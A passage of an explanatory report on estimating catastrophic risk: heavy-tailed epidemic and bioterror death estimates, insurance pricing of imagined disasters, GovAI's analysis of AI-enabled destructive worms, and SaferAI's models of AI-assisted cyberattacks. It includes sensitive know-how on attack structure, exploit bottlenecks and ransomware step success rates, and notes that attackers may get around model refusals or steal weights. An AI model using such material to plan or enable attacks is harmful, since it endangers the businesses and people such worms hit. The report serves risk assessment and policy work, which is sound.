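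An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population, then 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For epidemics above the cut-off, the estimated average was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. For all epidemics, it was about 7 million. These are averages per epidemic, so calculating expected deaths per year would also require an estimate of how often epidemics happen.

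The way diseases spread helps explain such a heavy tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that death tolls can have an infinite average even when the growth rates behind them vary much less wildly. In a simplified example, every time an outbreak doubles, it has a 65% chance of doubling again. Only about 1.3% of outbreaks double ten times, but those that do become about a thousand times larger. The sizes closely follow a power law with an exponent of 0.62, which gives them an infinite average. If the chance of doubling again is below 50%, the exponent is above 1 and the average is finite.

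Historical death tolls are often little more than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, and in a separate test left out up to seven epidemics at a time. In both tests, the exponent still implied an infinite average.

A more serious objection is that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, could explain the same 72 epidemics equally well, as Corral (2020) showed in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. He generated 72 artificial epidemics from that curve, and they produced almost the same patterns as the real ones in the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the log-normal were correct. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

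Corral's result means that the infinite average is unproven, but his fitted curve still gives an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of that average comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than are alive. Under either curve, the average depends heavily on how the analyst treats epidemic sizes that nobody has observed.

The frequency of epidemics is uncertain too. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues studied four centuries of epidemics and found that their rate varied widely over time. They measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% across periods since 1600. In the 2021 paper, they estimated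 that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change causes more diseases to pass from animals to people.

### From small biological attacks to extinction

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) extended the method to human extinction. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research and assumed one biological attack a year. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. They assumed that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction, which gave a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

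They made a similar calculation for war, with an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed more than 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. This gave an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million a year. They called the approach naive and recommended it only for comparing orders of magnitude.

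Expecting accuracy even to within an order of magnitude is optimistic when the curve extends so far beyond the data. If the exponent were 1.4, as for terrorism in general, the chance that an attack kills 5 billion people would be about 500 million times smaller. A lower exponent is plausible for biological weapons because diseases spread, but the estimates also look doubtful for attacks closer in size to those on record. Under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, there is a 54% chance that at least one biological attack in 40 years kills more than 2,749 people, whereas Clauset and Woodard estimated 2.3% for chemical and biological attacks together. Part of the difference arises because, in the formula, every attack kills at least one person. In the data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 caused any deaths.

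This suggests that the terrorism estimate is too high for the past, but it could still be too low for the future. Participants in an informal survey at a 2008 conference, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used, gave a median estimate of a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, it is roughly 150 times the yearly risk from the terrorism calculation. The respondents could consider future technology, which the power law left out.

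### Losses from cyberattacks

Researchers have done less work of this kind on cyber losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review of cyber-insurance methods by Awiszus and colleagues, which found relatively few papers that analysed data on the size of losses. Some related evidence comes from operational losses, which companies suffer when their staff, systems or procedures fail. Cirillo and Taleb name these and war deaths as the only quantities they know of that are as prone to extreme values as deaths from epidemics.

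Cyber losses could well have a heavy tail, since a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies at once. But operational losses also include ordinary fraud and error, so an exponent fitted to them may not apply to losses from a worm. Insurers have instead used written scenarios to assess that risk.

### When AI changes the pattern

All of these methods assume that future events will come from the same process as past ones. If AI only made attacks more frequent, an analyst could keep the curve and increase the number of attacks, as Clauset and Woodard did in their forecasts. But AI might help most with the largest attacks, which would lower the exponent. A drop from 1.4 to 1.2 would make an attack that reached the cut-off of 10 deaths about three times as likely to match the toll of 11 September and ten times as likely to kill a million people, so a small change in the exponent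 matters more the further an estimate goes beyond the record.

AI might also enable attacks unlike any in the data. Most attacks in a terrorism database involve bombs and guns, so a change confined to biological weapons would hardly affect the fitted curve until a large attack happened.

Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that technology changes over time. Their data also include only attacks that governments failed to prevent, so their estimates assume that prevention stays as effective as before. The estimates leave out how attackers adapt to new defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that historical data miss what they consider the primary source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons. They also say that better vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude. The objection therefore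 makes estimates based on past events less reliable, but it doesn't show that they are too low.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* proposes supplementing the record of past disasters with imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues want to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They divide catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing new scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, so that people can estimate their probability and cost.

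Under the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues, an agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed account of an imagined catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. They also update their estimates for disasters that have occurred. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the scenario and starts another round. The proposal keeps the writers separate from the underwriters so that a frightening story can still receive a very low probability.

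Their calculation begins with a standard insurance formula:

total loss up to time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Carpenter and colleagues calculate this separately for observed and imagined events and add the results:

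expected loss per year = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

Suppose a familiar type of cyberattack happens once every five years and costs $2 billion on average, for an expected loss of $400 million a year. If underwriters also give an imagined $100 billion attack a 0.5% chance each year, the expected loss rises by $500 million to $900 million. An analyst who used only past attacks would report less than half of that total.

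Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks imagined events will calculate a lower expected loss than one who includes them. This follows almost directly from adding a second term to the formula, and it doesn't show that the higher estimate is more accurate. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero. They also accept that underwriters who greatly exaggerate a danger could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

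The formula has other limits. It requires the average loss to be finite, so if losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the analyst must first set a maximum loss, as Cirillo and Taleb did using world population. It also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate, although Carpenter and colleagues recognise that several attacks may follow the discovery of a new software flaw. If two scenarios describe versions of the same attack, adding their expected losses counts some of the harm twice.

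Carpenter and colleagues do not report a trial of the full procedure. Their main precedent is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sends insurers detailed scenarios such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The insurers estimate the losses they would face, but for the Atlanta scenario they do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. The precedent therefore does not test the frequency estimates, which affect expected loss as much as the cost does. Carpenter and colleagues say that the best way to find out whether their process is useful is to try it. A trial could show whether separate groups of underwriters give similar probabilities to the same scenario, but if those probabilities are well below 1% a year, checking them against real events could take centuries.

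## A computer worm worse than NotPetya

Estimates of the cost of a global computer worm can start from two precedents. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately. In May 2017, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. About six weeks later, Russian hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine. It also displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered the data.

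In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used these attacks to estimate how much damage a worse worm could do and how much AI might add to the risk. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, and counted only economic losses, so their figures leave out deaths, espionage and political effects. They concluded that a worst-case version of the 2017 worms could have cost about $100 billion. They also estimated that AI with a particular ability would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected harm.

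### Why powerful exploits are the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and a fast, destructive worm needs an unusually powerful one. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code on a remote machine, gives at least administrator-level control of it, and works on more than 10 million systems. They argue that developing such an exploit is much harder than all the other work of making a worm.

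Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is a leak of powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the exploits and published them in April 2017. WannaCry appeared four weeks later and NotPetya within three months, and both used the stolen code. They are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

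Prices also suggest that exploits are harder to develop than the code that does the damage. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while code that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the best known of the leaked exploits.

Earlier worms suggest that many people would launch one if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers, some apparently just to show off their skill. Then Microsoft and other companies introduced better email filters and regular security updates, and few of the worms recorded after that came from amateurs. Halstead and Righetti worry that AI could make amateurs capable of such attacks again.

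The leak also suggests that exploits are not the only obstacle. After the Shadow Brokers published the code, anyone could download it, but no lone hacker used it to make a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most users had updated their machines. Even WannaCry's state-backed developers made many mistakes. So an amateur with an AI system that could only write exploits might still fail. But Halstead and Righetti think that an AI system good at writing exploits would probably be good at the remaining tasks too, since both depend on general programming ability.

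Attackers might also manage without an elite exploit by combining several weaker ones, relying on victims to visit an infected website, or building a worm that changes its own code to evade defences. Halstead and Righetti left these possibilities to future work, although AI might make some of them practical sooner. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) already explores worms that adapt as they spread, using a prototype. Scientific American reports that the researchers confined it to an isolated virtual environment.

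### What the 2017 worms cost

Published damage figures for older worms are mostly unreliable. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the dataset of major attacks that Halstead and Righetti use, warns that its damage estimates come with no explanation of the method and cannot be verified. The dataset lists damage of $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom, a year later. But estimates of SoBig's damage given at a congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the early estimates came from consultancies that did not share their methods and may have had an incentive to report large numbers.

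Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer records the highest figure, so reading his dataset as a list of best estimates will exaggerate the damage. He uses the highest figures partly to show that cyber risk is lower than many people claim even if those figures are right. Halstead and Righetti use the dataset only to see how often major worms appeared and who released them.

For NotPetya, they found only one academic estimate with a documented method, published by Crosignani and colleagues in 2023. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared businesses further down those companies' supply chains with similar businesses without that connection, and found that the connected ones had lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total was $9.1 billion in 2017 prices, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices, and four-fifths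 of it was supply-chain losses.

This total could be too high because a customer who can't buy from one company may buy from a rival, or wait and buy later, so the economy as a whole loses less than that company does. It could also be too low because it excludes governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti adjusted for the excluded victims and for lower incomes in Ukraine, and estimated a total of roughly $17 billion.

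Halstead and Righetti also tried a simpler method. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its gross domestic product (GDP), or about $560 million. Dividing this by an estimated 500,000 infected computers gives about $1,100 each. They assumed that an infection cost more in richer countries, in proportion to income per person, and arrived at a global total of $2.6 billion. They trusted this figure less than the estimate by Crosignani and colleagues and settled on about $10 billion.

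The cost of WannaCry is even less certain. Halstead and Righetti estimated that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected computer, and assumed that WannaCry, which did less damage to each machine, cost at most that much per computer. WannaCry infected 230,000 computers, which gives an upper bound of about $4 billion. But this bound depends on the number of NotPetya infections, which comes from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company. If NotPetya infected half as many computers, each infection cost twice as much, and the bound for WannaCry doubles.

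Halstead and Righetti based their low estimate for WannaCry on losses at the English National Health Service (NHS), one of the best-known victims. Researchers had put the cost to hospitals and other specialist services at about £6 million, and they scaled this up to about $1 billion worldwide. The British government's figure for the NHS was £92 million. If every part of the world economy had suffered in proportion to the NHS, the £6 million figure would imply global losses of $4.4 billion, and the £92 million figure would imply $68 billion. Halstead and Righetti preferred a range of $1 billion to $4 billion but said they had less confidence in it than in the NotPetya figure.

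Despite this uncertainty, the two worms may have been the most costly cyberattacks ever. A US government review of other large incidents found that the most expensive one, the theft of personnel records from a federal agency, cost $760 million.

### Worst-case versions of the same attacks

Both worms did less damage than they could have. WannaCry had a built-in kill switch that checked for an unregistered web address, and a security researcher stopped most of the damage after seven hours by registering the address. NotPetya targeted Ukraine and reached other countries mainly through companies with Ukrainian offices. Microsoft had also released updates that fixed the flaws both worms exploited before either attack began. Halstead and Righetti therefore asked what the worms would have cost in 2017 without these limits.

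Halstead and Righetti calculated what WannaCry would have cost if no kill switch or updates had stopped it. They assumed that the number of infected computers would have kept doubling about every 1.2 hours, as researchers had estimated it was doing, and that each new infection would have cost as much as the earlier ones. They took $2 billion as the cost of the actual attack, or about $8,700 per computer.

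| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual attack) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

The last row is impossible even under the model's own assumptions, because only about 400 million computers ran the vulnerable versions of Windows. The calculation is also very sensitive to timing. If defenders stopped the worm after eight extra hours instead of twelve, the damage would be about 90% lower.

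Two other calculations scale NotPetya's damage in Ukraine up to the whole world. If a global version had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, as the finance minister claimed for Ukraine, the total would have been $408 billion. But in the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The other calculation applies a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers to the world's 2 billion computers, which gives 100 million destroyed. Halstead and Righetti assumed that each would cost $500 to replace and gave a total of $25 billion, although those inputs multiply to $50 billion. Both replacement totals leave out lost business, which made up most of the cost of the real attack.

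These methods give estimates from $6 billion, if WannaCry had spread for only two more hours, to $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti settled on about $100 billion for two main reasons. First, the worm would have slowed down as defenders disconnected machines and installed updates, and as it ran out of new computers to infect. They thought this made damage above $200 billion less plausible. Second, the cost per computer would have fallen. A company that has shut down because a tenth of its machines are infected loses much less when the worm reaches the rest, and a method for cleaning one machine works on many others. Their subjective guess was that this made damage above $100 billion less plausible.

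The slowdown from running out of targets explains little of this reduction. Suppose the worm spreads along the standard S-shaped curve for epidemics, with 400 million possible victims and no response from defenders. After 13 extra hours it has infected about 205 million computers, roughly half the number in the table, and after 18 hours it has infected about 95% of possible victims. At $8,700 each, even 205 million infections would cost about $1.8 trillion. Most of the reduction to $100 billion must therefore come from defenders who react within hours and from lower costs per machine. Halstead and Righetti did not calculate either effect, so their worst case depends more on judgement than on the formulas.

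### Lloyd's estimates for the Bashe attack

Halstead and Righetti compared their figure with the Bashe scenarios, which Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019. In these scenarios, an employee opens a malicious email, and ransomware spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the victims' address books. Lloyd's described the scenarios as unlikely but plausible, so they are illustrative worst cases, like the British government's planning scenarios.

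| | Mildest version | Middle version | Most severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running the targeted systems | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

The most severe version also deletes backup files. In all three versions, lost output and consumption account for most of the direct losses, while ransom payments come to only $1 billion or $2 billion. Lloyd's used data on trade between industries to calculate the indirect losses, such as those of customers whose suppliers had shut down, but did not explain the calculation in detail.

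The Bashe totals are close to $100 billion, but Lloyd's reached them with different assumptions. In the mildest version, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers, costing about $2,800 each. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $8,700 per computer would bring the total for the same number of computers to about $260 billion. Lloyd's lower figure gave Halstead and Righetti a reason to think theirs was too high.

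Lloyd's may have underestimated how far a worm can spread inside a company. Its scenarios infect about 15% of the computers at a typical affected company, and the modellers treated a little over 40% as the technical limit. WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, and NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at a Ukrainian bank. A worm that didn't need anyone to open an email might also reach more companies. But Lloyd's may have overestimated how many devices a worm could infect, because the two worse versions of its scenario target systems that run on nearly all the world's devices, whereas WannaCry could infect only about a fifth of computers. These errors might partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

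All of these estimates describe 2017 or a world much like it. Newer versions of Windows resisted both worms, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code, so a worm would now have to be more complex to do the same damage. Halstead and Righetti therefore placed the worst cases near the top of what is feasible today and adopted $150 billion as a "rough upper bound". Lloyd's most severe version costs more, and they offered no argument that a larger loss is impossible, so the bound is not strict. They acknowledged that judging today's defences properly would require classified knowledge of what attackers can do.

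### How much AI would add

To estimate how much AI would add to expected harm, Halstead and Righetti first defined a specific AI ability. In their scenario, Elite Exploit Uplift, a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. They also assumed that developers had released these models with open weights and no safeguards. Respondents can base their estimates on this precise condition, and AI developers can see what they would need to test.

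Their model divides possible attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch a destructive worm in a given year by the chance that at least one of them is willing to. If the result for each group is p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

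The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one group attacks. The formula covers only the first major attack in a year because Halstead and Righetti could not predict whether that attack would frighten companies into improving their defences or inspire imitators.

By their own median estimates, the yearly chance of an attack without further progress in AI is about 2.9% from the most capable states, such as Russia and China, and about 1.3% from states such as North Korea and Iran. All other groups together add less than 0.1%, because they can't develop the exploits. The total is about 4.2%, so if an attack costs $10 billion, the expected harm is about $420 million a year.

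Suppose AI gives professional hackers who work alone a 25% chance of developing an elite exploit and changes nothing else. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that these hackers could do the rest of the work at 8%, and the chance that at least one would be willing at 85%. Multiplying the three gives 1.7% a year, which raises the total chance of an attack from about 4% to about 6%. But if AI also raised their chance of completing the rest of the work from 8% to 50%, this group would have a 10.6% chance of attacking each year, and the total would be about 14%. The added risk depends heavily on whether AI helps with the whole project or only with its hardest step.

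The model also handles large groups crudely. Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a group have the same ability, although in their scenario a quarter of the hackers succeed and the rest fail. If there is an 85% chance each year that at least one of many thousands of hackers is willing, and each decides independently, an average of about 1.9 are willing. If a random quarter of all the hackers can write the exploit, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 38%. Multiplying 85% by 25%, as the model does, gives only 21%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that including the number of attackers separately might have been better.

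The final calculation used simulations to combine a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the damage from an attack with the uncertainty in the other estimates. AI uplift added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected harm. This prediction depends on the scenario coming true, and the 90% intervals around the estimates span one to two orders of magnitude.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts replied in July and August 2025, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version of the survey. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts replied to a second round in December 2025 and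 January 2026.

In the first round, respondents estimated the overall danger without using the model. The reported increases imply that the median expert saw about a 12% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if AI did not improve, and the median superforecaster about 5%.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
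| Chance of a $10 billion worm with AI uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms with AI uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought AI uplift would make a worm causing $10 billion in damage at least three times as likely. They disagreed more about the risk without AI progress. The experts' estimate of that risk was almost as high as the superforecasters' estimate with AI progress.

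The gap between the medians for total expected damage is $52 billion a year for experts and $23 billion for superforecasters, far more than the model's $1 billion to $10 billion. This is partly because respondents counted every attack in the year, while the model includes only the first. Halstead and Righetti still found the respondents' starting figures implausible. Two worms since 2009, costing about $1 billion and $10 billion, suggest an average loss of around $1 billion a year, a tenth or less of what respondents expected. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the difference, since a few very large attacks probably cause most of the damage.

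The historical average isn't decisive, though, because respondents also allowed for attacks much larger than any on record. The median respondent in each group gave roughly a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026 without further AI progress. That possibility alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to expected harm. Even if the chance had been 0.1% every year since 2009, there would most likely have been no such attack, so the historical record doesn't rule out that estimate. But accepting it means accepting that losses could be at least six times as large as Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound. If cyber losses are heavy-tailed, expected harm depends mainly on the largest loss the analyst includes.

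Disagreement was sharpest over who would attack. Halstead and Righetti and the median respondent in each group thought that at least one lone hacker would probably release a destructive worm if able to, although individual answers varied widely. For teams of about ten experienced hackers, such as established criminal gangs, Halstead and Righetti put the chance at 4% a year, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Halstead and Righetti reasoned that criminals make more money from targeted attacks and fear the police attention that a global worm would bring. They say the gang behind the 2008 Conficker worm never used it for a major attack, because it had spread so widely that the security industry was watching. For the most capable states, the median expert put the chance at 35%, the superforecasters at 5%, and Halstead and Righetti at 3%.

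Respondents also disagreed about whether states such as North Korea and Iran could develop an elite exploit within a year. Some experts put the chance at 1–5%, while several others thought it more likely than not. If these states already have the ability, AI adds less to the danger from them.

Halstead and Righetti warned that the results are fragile. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page version without Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, which avoided steering them towards a number, but they could not discuss their answers with each other. Most of the questions were about an imaginary test result, so nobody can ever score those answers. Only four experts estimated the attackers' willingness and ability in the second round, so one different reply could have moved the median a long way.

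### Forecasts that soon looked late

In the first round, respondents also predicted when AI would reach the level of ability in the scenario. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but the main text gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, a few months after the second round, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger cyber abilities than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti wrote that the forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning that AI might reach that level much sooner than respondents had expected.

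When respondents answered, AI models were already good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working exploits. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox web browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in Windows.

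These results do not show that Mythos meets the condition in the scenario. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all four features of an elite exploit, and the most powerful one worked on software with too few users. Anthropic's experts produced the results with a lot of computing power, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone. The results also came from Anthropic, without independent confirmation. Halstead and Righetti had not studied the model in depth, but they found it difficult to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would meet the condition.

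Anthropic first limited access to Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems, and did not release it as an open-weight model. The GovAI estimate of billions of dollars a year in damage therefore does not describe the risk from Mythos as Anthropic released it.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

AI can help defenders find and fix the same flaws that attackers want to exploit. Halstead and Righetti think the danger would probably rise at first, because AI can help people write exploits and security updates faster but does less to get users to install the updates. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days or more to install a security update. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti think 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months, and they expect the added risk to be greatest during that period. After about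 6 to 12 months, defenders might begin to benefit as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI before release, but the longer-term balance is unclear.

The survey asked how two release policies would change the risk compared with publishing an open-weight model without safeguards. Under one, the developer keeps control of the model, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. Under the other, the public gets the restricted model for four months while a small group of defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers) uses an unrestricted version. The developer then publishes the unrestricted version.

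The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual answers varied widely and some respondents expected little effect. These respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled hackers, while more capable attackers might get around the safeguards, or steal the model, remove its restrictions and sell exploits to others. Amateurs could then obtain powerful exploits without AI help, as they could after the Shadow Brokers leak.

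Respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to deal with many flaws, and some argued that the eventual open release would cancel out much of the benefit. Anthropic's initial release of Mythos resembled the first stage of this policy, but with about 150 organisations instead of seven and no commitment to publish the model afterwards. Halstead and Righetti recommended that AI companies test whether their models can develop elite exploits and consider safeguards if so, but they did not recommend either policy over the other.

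## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Halstead and Righetti modelled one rare type of cyberattack. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine other types, from email fraud by an amateur to sabotage of a power grid by state hackers. Each model estimates expected annual economic damage with and without AI. SaferAI presented the results as illustrations rather than forecasts and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

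### Choosing the scenarios

SaferAI defined each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. It ranked attackers on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and grouped targets using American and British lists of critical industries. It then worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose combinations that had been common and in which AI seemed likely to help. It dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid.

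| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized organisations | Email fraud that redirects invoice payments |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Deceptive emails that steal passwords for sale |
| About ten criminals | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
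| About ten criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| About ten criminals | Large firms | Ransomware |
| State hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage that causes local power cuts |
| State hackers | Major electricity company | Sabotage that cuts off about a million customers |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace company | Theft of secret designs |

The two ransomware models differ mainly in the size of the victim, and so do the two electricity models. SaferAI paired them to find out whether AI would help attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

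SaferAI divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining first access to a network. It kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack and no other step covered it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, also recommends listing the steps of an attack and stating the assumptions behind them.

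### Ransomware against small firms

In SaferAI's most fully developed model, groups of about ten criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They rent ransomware from a larger gang, which makes them its affiliates. They break in through a software flaw, copy the firm's data and encrypt the originals. Then they demand a ransom and threaten to publish the copies. They hope to get about $100,000 from each firm that pays.

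SaferAI first estimated how many such groups exist without help from AI. It started with about 700 affiliates of eight gangs and assumed that 200 were groups of this size. It then assumed that 40% of these groups attacked firms of this size, 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left about ten groups, with a 90% range from 1 to 40. All of these fractions are uncertain. Other sources that SaferAI cited found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those cases may not have involved encryption. Using 90% instead of 40% for the share that both encrypted and stole data would more than double the number of groups.

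SaferAI estimated the number of attempts each group would make a year in three ways. It got about 150 from the staff time available, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. It chose 200, with a 90% range from 75 to 500.

The estimate from past attacks is doubtful. It assumes that each person succeeds three or four times a year and that about 10% of attempts succeed, so a group of ten would make 300 to 400 attempts a year. The per-person figure is based partly on affiliates of the LockBit gang, who averaged about three victims a year each, but an affiliate can be a whole group. If a whole group succeeds only three or four times a year, the same calculation gives 30 to 40 attempts. Court cases against two LockBit affiliates support SaferAI's per-person reading, since each man had carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year.

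The attack has 11 steps, but SaferAI treated most of the preparation and data handling as likely to succeed. The five hardest technical steps were gaining access (60%), running malicious code (50%), obtaining administrator rights (70%), spreading through the network (65%) and encrypting the data (80%). Multiplying them gives:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

SaferAI rounded the overall chance that an attempt succeeds to 10%. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 200 times. About 30% of victims pay, so about 60 ransoms of $100,000 would total $6 million a year, and victims would also have to pay for recovery. This is a tiny part of all cybercrime because the scenario is so narrow.

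### Benchmarks and the Delphi study

To connect the abilities of AI models to these figures, SaferAI then reviewed two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find. It ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and described an AI model by the hardest task that model could solve.

To estimate how much such a model would help attackers, SaferAI ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss their estimates and reasons, and then revise their own in private. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the process is slow and costly, the study covered only ransomware against small firms. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, 50 in all. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest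 plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

In the discussion, experts disagreed about how many new attackers AI would create. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was gaining a gang's trust, since LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that was good at hacking would help criminals negotiate ransoms.

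The experts expected AI to help more with some of the technical steps. Several thought that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would make gaining access, or encrypting the data, almost certain to succeed. If both steps became certain and nothing else changed, the overall chance of success would rise from 11% to about 23%. If AI made all five steps certain, the chance would rise about ninefold, to 100%. The numbers of attackers and attempts have no such limit, and experts disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities.

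### Simulated experts

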